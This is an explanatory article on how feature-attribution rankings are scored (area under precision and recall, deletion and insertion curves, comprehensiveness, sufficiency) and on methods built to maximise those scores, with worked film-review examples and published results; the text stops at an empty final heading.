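# Can explanations that score well on feature-ranking metrics be trusted to show which inputs matter to a model?

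## What does a feature ranking claim, and how is it scored?

A feature attribution method explains a trained model's output on a single input by giving each feature of that input a number, with larger numbers for features that mattered more. These numbers are the attribution, and sorting the features by them gives a feature ranking. A feature can be a word in a text, a pixel in an image, a column in a table, or one measurement at one moment in a time series.

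Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods over the past decade, and the methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical orders, and 0 no relation). This disagreement has practical consequences. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) illustrates the purpose of explanations with a skin-cancer detector that may work by spotting surgical markings on the skin instead of the lesion. Someone checking the detector would notice this fault if the ranking put the markings on top, but would miss it if the lesion came first. Researchers mostly choose between rankings using numerical scores, and some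 newer methods search directly for the ranking with the best score.

### A four-word review

Suppose a model reads film reviews and returns the probability, between 0 and 1, that a review is positive. Training has already fixed its internal weights, so the model is simply a function *f* that turns text into a number. For the review "Superb acting, moving story" it returns 0.9. An attribution for this output might be 0.4 for "superb", 0.3 for "moving", 0.05 for "acting" and 0 for "story", which gives the ranking superb, moving, acting, story. (All figures for this review are hypothetical.)

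An attribution such as those four numbers can be read in more than one way, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. It can be read as a prediction of how far the output will move when each feature is changed, as only an order of importance, or as a way to pick out a set of features by taking the highest entries. Read as a prediction, the attribution for the review implies that deleting "superb" and "moving" together should lower the output by about 0.7. Read as an order, it implies only that "superb" matters more than "moving". If every number were ten times too large, the prediction would be badly wrong but the order would still be right.

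Different scores test different readings. Explanation infidelity, introduced by Yeh and colleagues, directly tests the predictive reading. It changes the input at random, multiplies each attribution by the size of the change in its feature, adds up the results, and squares the difference between that sum and the change in the output. A ranking metric depends mainly on the order of the features by attribution. Ranking metrics are by far the more common tool for comparing methods, and they are the subject here.

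Ranking features, even without scores, assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe this assumption in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* but do not endorse it. It fails easily in language. In "not bad", for example, each word's contribution to the meaning depends on the other.

The numbers themselves come from several families of calculation:

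- A gradient attribution measures how steeply the output changes under a tiny change to a feature. For text, the change applies to the embedding, the list of numbers that stands for a word inside the model. Integrated gradients, a refinement, averages that slope along a straight line from a neutral reference input to the real one and multiplies by the distance covered.
- Occlusion deletes one feature, leaves the rest in place and records the change in the output. If the review without "superb" gets 0.5, the word receives 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.
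- LIME runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and fits a linear regression to the outputs. The coefficients are the attribution.
- A Shapley attribution, the idea behind the SHAP method, adds the features one at a time to an empty input, records how much the output changes as each one arrives, and averages over all possible orders of arrival.

All of these are explanation methods, which produce attributions. A metric then scores the attribution. Methods and metrics are easy to confuse because both often delete features and record the model's output. Occlusion deletes features one at a time to build an attribution, whereas the most common metrics delete them cumulatively to test one. The difference matters for a review such as Zhou and Shah's "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where deleting any one adjective changes the output little because the other two remain.

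### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg argued for keeping the two apart at a time when many authors blurred them. They warn of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation looks sensible but misdescribes the model, the judge acts on reasons that played no part in the prediction, which may be worse than having no explanation. The same problem can arise with the film review. A ranking with "superb" and "moving" on top looks right to anyone who reads English, even if the model actually responded to the comma.

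For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject answer keys written by people, because an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) make a similar point about photographs in *RISE*. A model may recognise a car partly from the road beneath it, so a test that checks whether the highlighted pixels fall inside a box around the car would penalise an explanation for correctly including the road.

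*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) shows that a ranking can agree better with human judgment than another ranking and still pick out words that matter less to the model, at least as measured by deleting those words. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which annotators marked the passages that support each answer. On its film reviews, the researchers compared several attributions for the same classifier. Attention weights, numbers inside the network that set how much each word feeds into the next stage, agreed best with the human markings, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. But when the researchers deleted the top-ranked words, the classifier's output dropped by an average of 0.187 for LIME's ranking, 0.129 for attention's and 0.058 for random scores.

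Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026), so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions. For rankings, the two main kinds of proxy are comparing the ranking with an answer known in advance and running the model on altered inputs to see whether it behaves as the ranking implies.

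### Scoring a ranking against a known answer

An engineer can write a review scorer by hand so that its output depends only on the words "superb" and "moving". The engineer then knows which words matter and can grade an attribution by counting the words it gets right. Researchers call this known answer a planted ground truth. In this example, A and B are "superb" and "moving", and C and D are "acting" and "story", which don't affect the output.

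Precision and recall are calculated by selecting every feature whose value reaches a chosen cut-off. Precision is the share of the selected features that truly matter. Recall is the share of the important features that are selected. A very low cut-off selects every feature, so recall is perfect but precision is poor. A high cut-off usually gives high precision and low recall.

No single cut-off is obviously right, so the area under precision (AUP) and the area under recall (AUR) average over all of them. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, give the definition. Let *T* be the set of truly important features and *S*(τ) the set of features whose value is at least τ. Then

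$$P(\tau)=\frac{|T\cap S(\tau)|}{|S(\tau)|},\qquad R(\tau)=\frac{|T\cap S(\tau)|}{|T|},$$

$$\mathrm{AUP}=\int_0^1 P(\tau)\,d\tau,\qquad \mathrm{AUR}=\int_0^1 R(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

The values must lie between 0 and 1 for this to work. When no feature reaches the cut-off, precision is zero divided by zero, which the definition does not cover. The calculations below count precision as zero in that case.

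Take an attribution that gives A 0.9, C 0.3, B 0.2 and D 0.1. An idle word has slipped in ahead of B. Cut-offs up to 0.1 select all four features, for a precision of 1/2. Cut-offs between 0.1 and 0.2 select A, C and B, for 2/3. Between 0.2 and 0.3 only A and C remain, for 1/2, and from 0.3 up to 0.9 only A does, for a perfect 1. Above 0.9 nothing passes. Weighting each precision by the width of its band gives

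$$0.1\cdot\tfrac12+0.1\cdot\tfrac23+0.1\cdot\tfrac12+0.6\cdot 1+0.1\cdot 0\approx 0.77 .$$

If the order stays A, C, B, D but the values change to 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the AUP drops to 0.52, because every cut-off up to 0.6 includes all four features and so gives a precision of 1/2. Even the perfect order A, B, C, D scores only 0.57 with these values, which is 0.20 less than the flawed order scored with more spread-out values. AUP therefore depends on the spread of the values as well as the order, and it can score a worse order above a better one.

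| Order | Values | AUP | AUP after rescaling | AUR | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, D | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The flawed order still scores higher than the perfect one if either of two conventions in this calculation is changed. Counting an empty selection as perfectly precise would add 0.1 to each AUP in the third column and leave the gaps between them unchanged. Crabbé and van der Schaar rescale the scores of competing methods so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, which also guarantees that at least one feature passes every cut-off. Rescaling this way reduces the flawed order's lead to less than 0.01.

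AUR is the average of the values that the attribution gives to the truly important features. An important feature with value 0.2 counts as found at every cut-off up to 0.2 and at none above, so it adds 0.2 to the integral before division by the number of important features. AUR therefore does not depend on the order of the features. An attribution that gave every feature a value of 1 would get a perfect AUR, and its AUP would equal the share of features that matter, which is 1/2 in this example.

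Average precision, in the last column of the table, does depend on order alone. It averages the precision at the position of each important feature in the ranking. It is one way of computing the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which plots precision against recall, whereas AUP uses a plot of precision against the cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues used AUPRC to measure agreement with the human markings in ERASER.

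#### Dynamask

The spread of the values also matters in published comparisons, including those that involve Crabbé and van der Schaar's own method, Dynamask. It explains models that read time series, such as the hourly measurements of a hospital patient. Dynamask fits a mask, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every measurement at every time step. Values near 1 leave the measurement unchanged, and values near 0 replace it with a blend of neighbouring time steps. An optimiser adjusts the mask to keep the model's output close to the original while keeping only a chosen fraction of the measurements. To make the mask readable at a glance, one term in the objective pushes every entry towards either 0 or 1, which spreads the values about as widely as possible.

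In Crabbé and van der Schaar's "state" experiment, each synthetic series has 200 time steps with three measurements at each step. A hidden switch decides which of two measurements sets the label at each step, so exactly one entry in three matters. They trained a recurrent neural network on 800 such series and compared their method, Dynamask, with eight others. Dynamask had a higher AUP than integrated gradients (0.88 against 0.56) but a lower AUR (0.70 against 0.78). They explain that integrated gradients gave high values to too many entries. After rescaling, 87% of its values were above 0.5, compared with 32% for Dynamask, when only a third of the entries mattered.

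They also report two scores that depend only on order, and the methods are much closer on these. AUPRC was 0.85 for Dynamask and 0.79 for integrated gradients. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen important entry ranks above a randomly chosen unimportant one, was 0.93 for Dynamask and 0.91 for integrated gradients. Dynamask's order was modestly better, and much of its lead on AUP seems to come from how its values are distributed. Even the modest difference in order may depend on how the scores are computed, because a nearly binary mask leaves many entries tied. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) reports that Dynamask's results on the same kind of data fell significantly under different rules for resolving ties and for joining the points of the precision-recall curve.

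In a simpler test from the same paper, AUP did not separate the methods at all. The model was a hand-written function that adds up the squares of a few entries in a grid of 50 measurements by 50 time steps. Every method had an AUP of 0.99 or 1.00. When few measurements mattered, AUR was 0.58 for Dynamask and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the rest, and the inventors concluded that Dynamask identified a much larger portion of the important entries. But AUR is only an average of values, so a low AUR doesn't necessarily mean that a method missed important entries. The squares in this function differ widely in size. An attribution that reported every entry's contribution exactly would give the largest entry a 1, most other important entries far less, and the idle entries 0. It would separate important entries from idle ones perfectly and still have a low AUR.

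Published AUP figures may not be comparable, because the name has been used for two different calculations. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) used the names AUP and AUR a year before Crabbé and van der Schaar. Its precision adds up attribution values, whereas theirs counts features. With A at 0.9 and C at 0.3 in the selection, the 2020 precision is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 instead of 1/2. Its curves also run over how much of the input the test has masked, rather than over cut-off values.

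These scores require a designer to set the correct answer in advance, but a trained model may not rely on the features the designer intended. For a real model on real data, researchers use the model itself to score the ranking.

### Scoring a ranking by querying the model

The basic test removes features in ranked order, most important first, and records the output after each removal. If the ranking is right, the output should fall fast. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this into a score for images. They treat a heatmap as nothing more than an ordered list of locations. Write *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ for the input after the removal of its top *k* features, so that *x*⁽⁰⁾ is the intact input, and let *L* be the number of removals. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop:

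$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\right].$$

Samek and colleagues then average this figure over all the images in a dataset. A larger value is better.

For the film review, suppose the output starts at 0.9, falls to 0.5 when "superb" is removed, to 0.2 when "moving" is also removed, and to 0.1 when "acting" is removed too. The drops from the starting output are 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, which average 0.475. A ranking that put "acting" first, then "superb", then "moving" might produce the outputs 0.9, 0.85, 0.45 and 0.1. The output starts and ends at the same values but falls later, so the average drop is only 0.325.

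Petsiuk and colleagues use the same kind of curve. Their deletion area is the area under the model's output plotted against the fraction of pixels removed, so a smaller area is better. If we approximate the area by the curve's average height, the deletion area for the review is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1)/4 = 0.425, which is 0.9 minus the AOPC of 0.475. For a single input and the same set of removals, the two scores therefore always agree on which ranking is better.

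For a model that outputs probabilities, the deletion area lies between 0 and 1. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) interpret a deletion area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be deleted before the classifier no longer detects the albatross at all. This interpretation is exact only if the output stays at 1 and then drops to 0 in one step, because a curve that falls gradually can enclose the same area. If a model predicts a quantity such as a house price, its output need not start near 1 or end near 0, so Hama and colleagues instead measure the area between the curve and a straight line from its first point to its last.

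Testers also choose how much of the input to remove. Petsiuk and colleagues remove every pixel. Samek and colleagues stopped after removing 100 patches of nine by nine pixels, or 15.7% of the image. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) lists studies that stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. In the review, deleting the last word, "story", might leave the output at 0.1. That extra step would raise the AOPC from 0.475 to 0.54 without changing the ranking, so two scores are comparable only if their tests stopped at the same point.

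#### Adding features back

The insertion test runs in the other direction. It starts from an empty input, adds features from most to least important, and measures the area under the curve of the model's output. A fast rise gives a large area, which is a good score. Suppose the model returns 0.1 for no words, 0.55 for "superb", 0.85 for "superb" and "moving", 0.9 after "acting" is added, and still 0.9 after "story" is added. The average height of the curve is 0.66.

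Insertion does not simply repeat deletion backwards. The deletion test asks what the model does without the top features, and the insertion test asks what it does with nothing else. Text researchers have separate names for the two properties. For a chosen set of words *R*, which they call a rationale, DeYoung and colleagues define

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R)=f(x)-f(x\setminus R),\qquad \text{sufficiency}(R)=f(x)-f(R),$$

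where *x* \ *R* is the text without those words and *f*(*R*) is the output for those words alone. High comprehensiveness is good, because the output fell when the words went. Low sufficiency is good, which is an awkward convention: the formula measures how far the rationale falls short of being sufficient. For "superb" and "moving" together, comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05. Sufficiency can even be negative when the model is more confident on the rationale than on the full text.

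Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give opposite results for the same feature. In the review with "great", "superb" and "beautiful", "superb" alone might be enough for a positive verdict, so its sufficiency is excellent. Deleting it leaves two other adjectives and hardly changes the output, so its comprehensiveness is poor. For this reason, Shanklin and colleagues put such scores in separate groups. AOPC and comprehensiveness test whether the output depends on the named features, while insertion area and sufficiency test whether those features can support the output by themselves.

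Both formulas apply to a set of words, so scoring an attribution requires a rule for choosing that set. In one version, DeYoung and colleagues take as many top-ranked words as human annotators marked on average in that dataset. In another, which they call AOPC after Samek's score, they average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. Zhou and Shah average over every possible number of words, from none to all. A paper that reports "comprehensiveness" may therefore mean any of these three calculations. The table gives the scores for the film review, with the test run to completion where the score is an average.

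| Score | What it measures | Better | Film review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | Average output as the top features go | Low | 0.36 |
| AOPC, or averaged comprehensiveness | Average drop as the top features go | High | 0.54 |
| Insertion area | Average output as the top features arrive | High | 0.66 |
| Averaged sufficiency | Average shortfall as the top features arrive | Low | 0.24 |
| Comprehensiveness of the top two words | Drop without them | High | 0.70 |
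| Sufficiency of the top two words | Shortfall with only them | Low | 0.05 |

#### What removal means

A computer can delete a word from a sentence, but every pixel in an image and every step in a time series must have some value, so whoever runs the test has to choose a replacement. Samek and colleagues fill each patch with random noise, arguing that a region is relevant if destroying its content in arbitrary ways lowers the output. Petsiuk and colleagues fill deleted regions with a constant colour. For insertion, they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because a classifier can classify an oval patch of real pixels on a plain canvas as a balloon. They do not use blur for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

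For text, Zhou and Shah delete the words, while other researchers replace them with a mask token or a vector of zeros. Any of these choices can produce an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the model's training data, such as a sentence with half its words missing. The problem also affects explanation methods that alter parts of the input. In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) raise it about two such methods, Dynamask and one of its successors.

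#### Names that look alike

The abbreviations are easy to confuse. A catalogue of evaluation methods kept by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists three areas for perturbation curves. AOPC is the area over the curve, and AUPC is the area under it. ABPC is the area between two curves, one from deleting the most relevant features first and the other from deleting the least relevant first. The similarly named AUP is unrelated to perturbation. Here it always means the area under precision, as Crabbé and van der Schaar define it, and the areas under perturbation curves are called deletion area and insertion area. The catalogue also notes that adding the most relevant features first produces the same partial inputs as deleting the least relevant first, in reverse order. A paper that reports deletion in "least relevant first" order is therefore in effect reporting an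 insertion test, provided the replacement value is the same.

A deeper difference between AUP and the scores that query the model is that AUP depends on the attribution values as well as their order, as the worked example showed. Zhou and Shah call a metric value-agnostic if it gives the same score to any two attributions with the same order. Deletion area, insertion area, AOPC, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are all value-agnostic because they use the attribution values only to order the features. An input with *L* features has at most *L*! different orders (the product of all whole numbers up to *L*), so a value-agnostic metric can give it at most *L*! different scores. The four-word review has 24 orders, and a computer can score them all and keep the best.

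## What happens when an explanation is built to maximise the score?

If a metric measures the quality of an explanation, the best explanation is the one with the highest score, and a computer can search for it. Zhou and Shah pointed out that researchers rarely do this. Researchers usually start from an idea of what importance means, such as the slope of the output, build a method around it, and then report that the method scores well on a metric such as comprehensiveness. Zhou and Shah asked why anyone who trusts the metric wouldn't search for the highest-scoring explanation directly.

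Zhou and Shah tested two possible answers and found little support for either. One is that searching for the highest-scoring explanation is too hard. The other is that the search would produce explanations that do well on a single formula and badly on everything else. That would be a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it.

An explanation is said to solve a metric if no other explanation of the same prediction scores higher. Some existing methods do this without a search. For example, one metric records how often deleting the top-ranked word changes the predicted class. Occlusion scores each word by the effect of deleting it, so its top word is always the one most likely to change the class. Anyone who defined quality by this metric would have no reason to use another method.

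### Searching for the best order

Zhou and Shah chose a more demanding target, averaged comprehensiveness minus averaged sufficiency. The original output *f*(*x*) appears in both and cancels, which leaves

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(\hat{x}^{(k)})-f(x^{(k)})\right],$$

where $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ contains only the top *k* features and $x^{(k)}$ contains everything else. Δ is therefore the insertion area minus the deletion area. For the four-word film review, it is 0.54 − 0.24 = 0.30.

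Trying every order is feasible for the review but not for the sentences in Zhou and Shah's experiment, which have 19 words on average and so about 10¹⁷ orders. But Δ is a sum in which each term depends only on the top of the ranking, so a computer can score the first few places before it fills the rest. Beam search makes use of this. It builds rankings one place at a time and keeps a fixed number of the best partial rankings, called the beam. With a beam of two, the search for the review runs as follows:

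1. Try each word in first place. "Superb" alone gives 0.55 and the review without it gives 0.5, for a score of 0.05. If "moving" alone gives 0.45 and the review without it gives 0.6, "moving" scores −0.15. "Acting" and "story" do worse, so the search drops them as first words.
2. Extend both survivors with every remaining word. "Superb, moving" adds 0.85 − 0.2 = 0.65, for a running total of 0.70. "Moving, superb" adds the same amount but reaches only 0.50. The other four extensions total 0.20 or less, and the search drops them.
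3. Continue until every word has a place. The winner is superb, moving, acting, story.

Zhou and Shah used a beam width of 100, so ranking 19 words means scoring fewer than 20,000 partial rankings. The search can still miss the best order, because it never returns to a partial ranking it has dropped. A final step shifts the ranks so that, as far as possible, words that count against the prediction get negative values. The search produces only an order, so the sizes of these values carry no meaning.

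They ran the search on a publicly available version of the language model RoBERTa that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The search scored 0.740 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.682 for LIME, the best of five established methods. On sufficiency, where lower is better, it scored 0.020 and LIME scored 0.033. A random order scored 0.218 on comprehensiveness and 0.212 on sufficiency. The search took 4.37 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME's 4.75. With a beam of one, it took only 0.38 seconds and still reached a Δ of 0.697, compared with 0.649 for LIME. The difficulty of the search is therefore no reason to avoid it, at least for short texts.

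### Does the winner do well elsewhere?

To see whether the search had merely fitted one formula, Zhou and Shah scored the same explanations on four other metrics.

| Metric | Better | Search | LIME | Occlusion | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often deleting the top word changes the class | High | 25.0% | 25.5% | 26.4% | 3.4% |
| Share of words deleted before the class changes | Low | 25.2% | 28.1% | 40.6% | 72.3% |
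| Rank correlation between attribution and the effect of deleting each word alone | High | 0.438 | 0.527 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| How steadily the output rises as words arrive, least important first | High | 0.423 | 0.342 | 0.396 | 0.599 |

Occlusion does best on the first and third metrics by definition. The search does best on the share of words deleted, but this metric uses the same shortened sentences as comprehensiveness, so the result is weak evidence that the search does well more generally. The search does worse than LIME on the correlation with single deletions.

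In the last row, a random order beats every real method. Zhou and Shah traced this to a fault in the metric. A good ranking puts words that count against the prediction at the bottom, so they are added first. The output therefore falls before it rises, and it falls further when the ranking is better. A random order mixes words that count for and against the prediction, so the output rises more steadily.

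The search may also exploit quirks of the model. A word could rank high because deleting it from one odd, half-empty sentence happens to change the output a lot. Such a ranking should score much worse when its order changes slightly, so Zhou and Shah added random noise to each word's rank and scored the result again. The search's comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than that of the other methods but was still the highest when the noise had a standard deviation of four places. The lead therefore probably doesn't depend on a few lucky positions. The test is weaker evidence against quirks that affect half-empty sentences in general, because deleting words in the noisy order also produces such sentences.

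#### Planted features

The planted-feature tests are more independent because the correct answers come from outside the metric. Zhou and Shah replaced the reviews' labels with random ones, so that the original text no longer predicted the label. They then planted clues to the new labels and trained models on the altered reviews. The clue was a single added word, an added sentence, or a systematic choice between common words, such as "a" for one class and "the" for the other. They altered both classes in half of the tests and only one class in the other half. The table gives precision, which is the share of the k top-ranked words that were planted, where k is the number of planted words.

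| Planted clue | Classes altered | Search | LIME | SHAP | Occlusion | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added word | Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Added word | One | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Added sentence | Both | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Added sentence | One | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Word choice | Both | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
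| Word choice | One | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The search won clearly in only one case, where a single class received an added sentence. Deleting that sentence produces a text that looks like the other class, so the output changes a great deal, which raises the comprehensiveness score. When both classes receive sentences, deleting one leaves a text with no clue to its class, and the search loses its advantage. Even in the case it won, Gradient and LIME both did better on a second measure, which records how far down the ranking one must go to find every planted word.

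On the ordinary sentiment model, the gradient method's Δ was only 0.218, the lowest of the real methods and less than a third of the search's 0.720. Yet when both classes had added sentences, the gradient method found slightly more of them than the search did. The comparison is loose, because planting features requires a different model, but the search's large lead on Δ did not come with a matching lead in finding the planted words.

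### Every metric is a definition

Zhou and Shah draw a general conclusion from solvability. Any metric defines an explanation method, namely "return whatever scores best". The reverse also holds. Take any method *d* and score an explanation *e* by how close it comes to the output of *d*:

$$m(x,e)=-\lVert e-d(x)\rVert .$$

Method *d* gets a perfect score on this metric. If *d* is LIME, the metric measures agreement with LIME, and LIME wins.

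LIME would score best on a metric that measured agreement with LIME, but that would not be evidence for LIME. Similarly, when a method searches for explanations with high comprehensiveness and then wins on comprehensiveness, the win shows that the search works. Any case for the explanation needs a separate reason to prefer comprehensiveness over agreement with LIME. Tests with planted features avoid this circularity because the explanation method has no access to the correct answers. Zhou and Shah also propose judging explanations by their measurable usefulness to people.

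### TRACE and the highest possible score

Beam search fixes the top of a ranking early. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, tried to get closer to the true maximum for images by improving the whole order at once. Their method, TRACE, divides a photograph into square patches, usually 49, and searches for the patch order that maximises Δ, the insertion area minus the deletion area.

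Wang and Wang prove that finding the best deletion order is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. They therefore use simulated annealing. The program starts from a random order, swaps two patches and computes the new score. It keeps every swap that improves the score. It also keeps some that lower it, with a probability that shrinks as the run goes on, to escape orders that no single swap improves. A run takes 5,000 swaps and about 200 seconds per image.

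To check how close TRACE comes to the maximum score, the researchers calculated a limit that no ranking can exceed. For each number *k*, they searched every possible set of *k* patches for the one whose removal lowers the model's output most. The limit may be unreachable, because a ranking can only add patches to the set it already has, and the best set of a given size need not contain the best smaller sets. TRACE's curves still almost matched the limit, and since the true maximum lies between the two, TRACE was close to the maximum. This is strong evidence, but it comes from images divided into 16 patches, which have 65,536 possible sets. The main experiments used 49 patches, which have too many possible sets to search, so the claim that TRACE is also close to the maximum there is an extrapolation.

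In the main experiments, the established methods scored far below TRACE. On ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, TRACE scored 31.69 with deleted patches set to zero. The score sums the gap in probability over the deletion steps, so this is an average gap of about 0.6 per step. Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from a late layer of the network, was the best established method and scored 16.24. Across six networks and three replacement values for deleted patches, TRACE scored at least 1.6 times as high as the best competitor. Choosing the best next patch at each step, without annealing, scored 27.09 on ResNet-18 in under a second.

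Wang and Wang also used their near-optimal ranking to study the metric without relying on the methods it is supposed to judge. They found that the result depends heavily on the size of the deleted pieces. When they deleted the same amount of an image in random order, small pieces lowered the output faster than large ones. Because the order was random, they attribute the difference to out-of-distribution inputs, since an image full of tiny holes is less like the network's training images than one with a few large gaps. They recommend deleting large patches instead of pixels. With 49 patches, the replacement value made little difference to the best score, which was 31.69 for zero, 32.51 for the mean colour and 33.84 for blur. However, these similar scores do not show that the same order is best for all three.

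Wang and Wang give one example of a near-optimal ranking exposing a fault in a model. They trained two classifiers to separate waterbirds from landbirds. One classifier's training images had balanced backgrounds, while the other's almost always showed waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. For a photograph of a waterbird on water, TRACE ranked the wings highest for the first classifier and the coastline highest for the second. This is the result one would hope for, but it rests on a single photograph. They conclude by warning that every metric has a ranking that maximises it, and they question whether that ranking is "the desired explanation".

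### Ra-NEM: training a network to rank pixels

Two hundred seconds per image is too slow for many uses, and a ranking of only 49 patches is coarse. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) instead train a second network that ranks all 50,176 pixels in one pass. They call this method Ra-NEM (Ranking Neural Explanation Mask).

The area under the insertion curve is the average output over every possible number *k* of visible pixels, which equals the expected output for a *k* chosen at random. Each training step can therefore pick a random *k*, give the model only the top *k* pixels, and adjust the ranking to raise the output for the original class, without computing the whole curve. Møller and colleagues use six values of *k* for each image at each step.

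Choosing the top *k* pixels creates a technical problem. Neural networks learn by following gradients, but a tiny change to one pixel's number usually leaves the order unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Part of the solution is the Gumbel top-*k* trick. The program adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, to each pixel's number *a*ᵢ and then takes the *k* largest. The result is the same as drawing *k* pixels one after another without replacement, where pixel *i* comes first with probability

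$$p(i)=\frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}} .$$

If the numbers for "superb", "moving", "acting" and "story" were 2, 1, 0 and 0, "superb" would come first in 61% of draws and "moving" in 22%. Because the draws are random, pixels just below the cut-off appear in some of them, so the network receives feedback on those pixels too. One random draw covers any *k*, while an earlier technique had to repeat its sampling step *k* times.

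In the second part of the solution, each pixel is either fully visible or fully replaced during the forward pass of training. During the backward pass, the program computes the gradient as if the mask were a smooth curve centred on the *k*-th largest value, so that every pixel near the cut-off has a usable slope.

The model being explained stays frozen while the masking network is trained. The masking network reads the model's internal representations of an image and turns them into a heatmap. Møller and colleagues trained it for ten passes over 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, which took about 12 to 16 minutes per model. For each training image, the program randomly chose whether to replace hidden pixels with zeros, blur or noise.

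#### Results on the target score

They tested Ra-NEM on 1,000 other photographs and four image models, scoring explanations by the insertion area minus the deletion area. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, which scores pixels by running the model on many randomly masked copies of the image. Ra-NEM took 0.004 seconds per image and RISE took almost 13.

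| Model | Ra-NEM | RISE | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 | RISE, 0.568 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.253 | NEMt, 0.440 |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.336 | Integrated gradients, 0.456 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 | RISE, 0.532 |

NEMt is an earlier masking network that selects a set of important pixels without ranking them. Ra-NEM's average lead is statistically significant against every competitor. For individual models, Møller and colleagues exclude three comparisons from their claim of significance: RISE on ResNet50, integrated gradients on ViT and NEMt on VGG16. The first two are the closest competitors on those models. When they retrained Ra-NEM five times for ResNet50, its score ranged from 0.581 to 0.602, so it always beat RISE, but by as little as 0.013.

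On VGG16, Ra-NEM came fifth on the score it was trained to maximise, so training for a metric does not guarantee the explanation that scores best on it. Møller and colleagues suspect that Ra-NEM's speed is the reason. Once trained, it predicts the heatmap for a new image without testing any altered copies, whereas RISE tests altered copies of each new image. Ra-NEM's prediction sometimes highlights the wrong area.

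#### Results on other measures

Møller and colleagues also report three measures that were not part of the training objective. The one most similar to that objective is the share of the image that must be deleted, in ranked order, before the predicted class changes. For ResNet50 this was 16.8% with Ra-NEM and 24.2% with RISE, and for ConvNeXt it was 21.2% with Ra-NEM and 43.8% with RISE. The test replaces deleted pixels with zero, as training did, so it is closely related to what was optimised, like the second row of Zhou and Shah's table.

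Of the two measures that do not involve deletion, the first records how much the heatmap changes when slight noise is added to the image. Ra-NEM had the best (lowest) average, 0.152. The runner-up, Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), scored 0.189 but ran on only three of the four models. On those three, Ra-NEM averaged 0.184, almost the same as IBA. A stable heatmap is not necessarily accurate, since one that never changed would get a perfect score. The second measure can detect such a heatmap, because it replaces the model's weights with random ones and checks whether the heatmap changes. The rank correlation between Ra-NEM's old and new heatmaps was 0.051, so its output does depend on the model.

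#### The choice of replacement value

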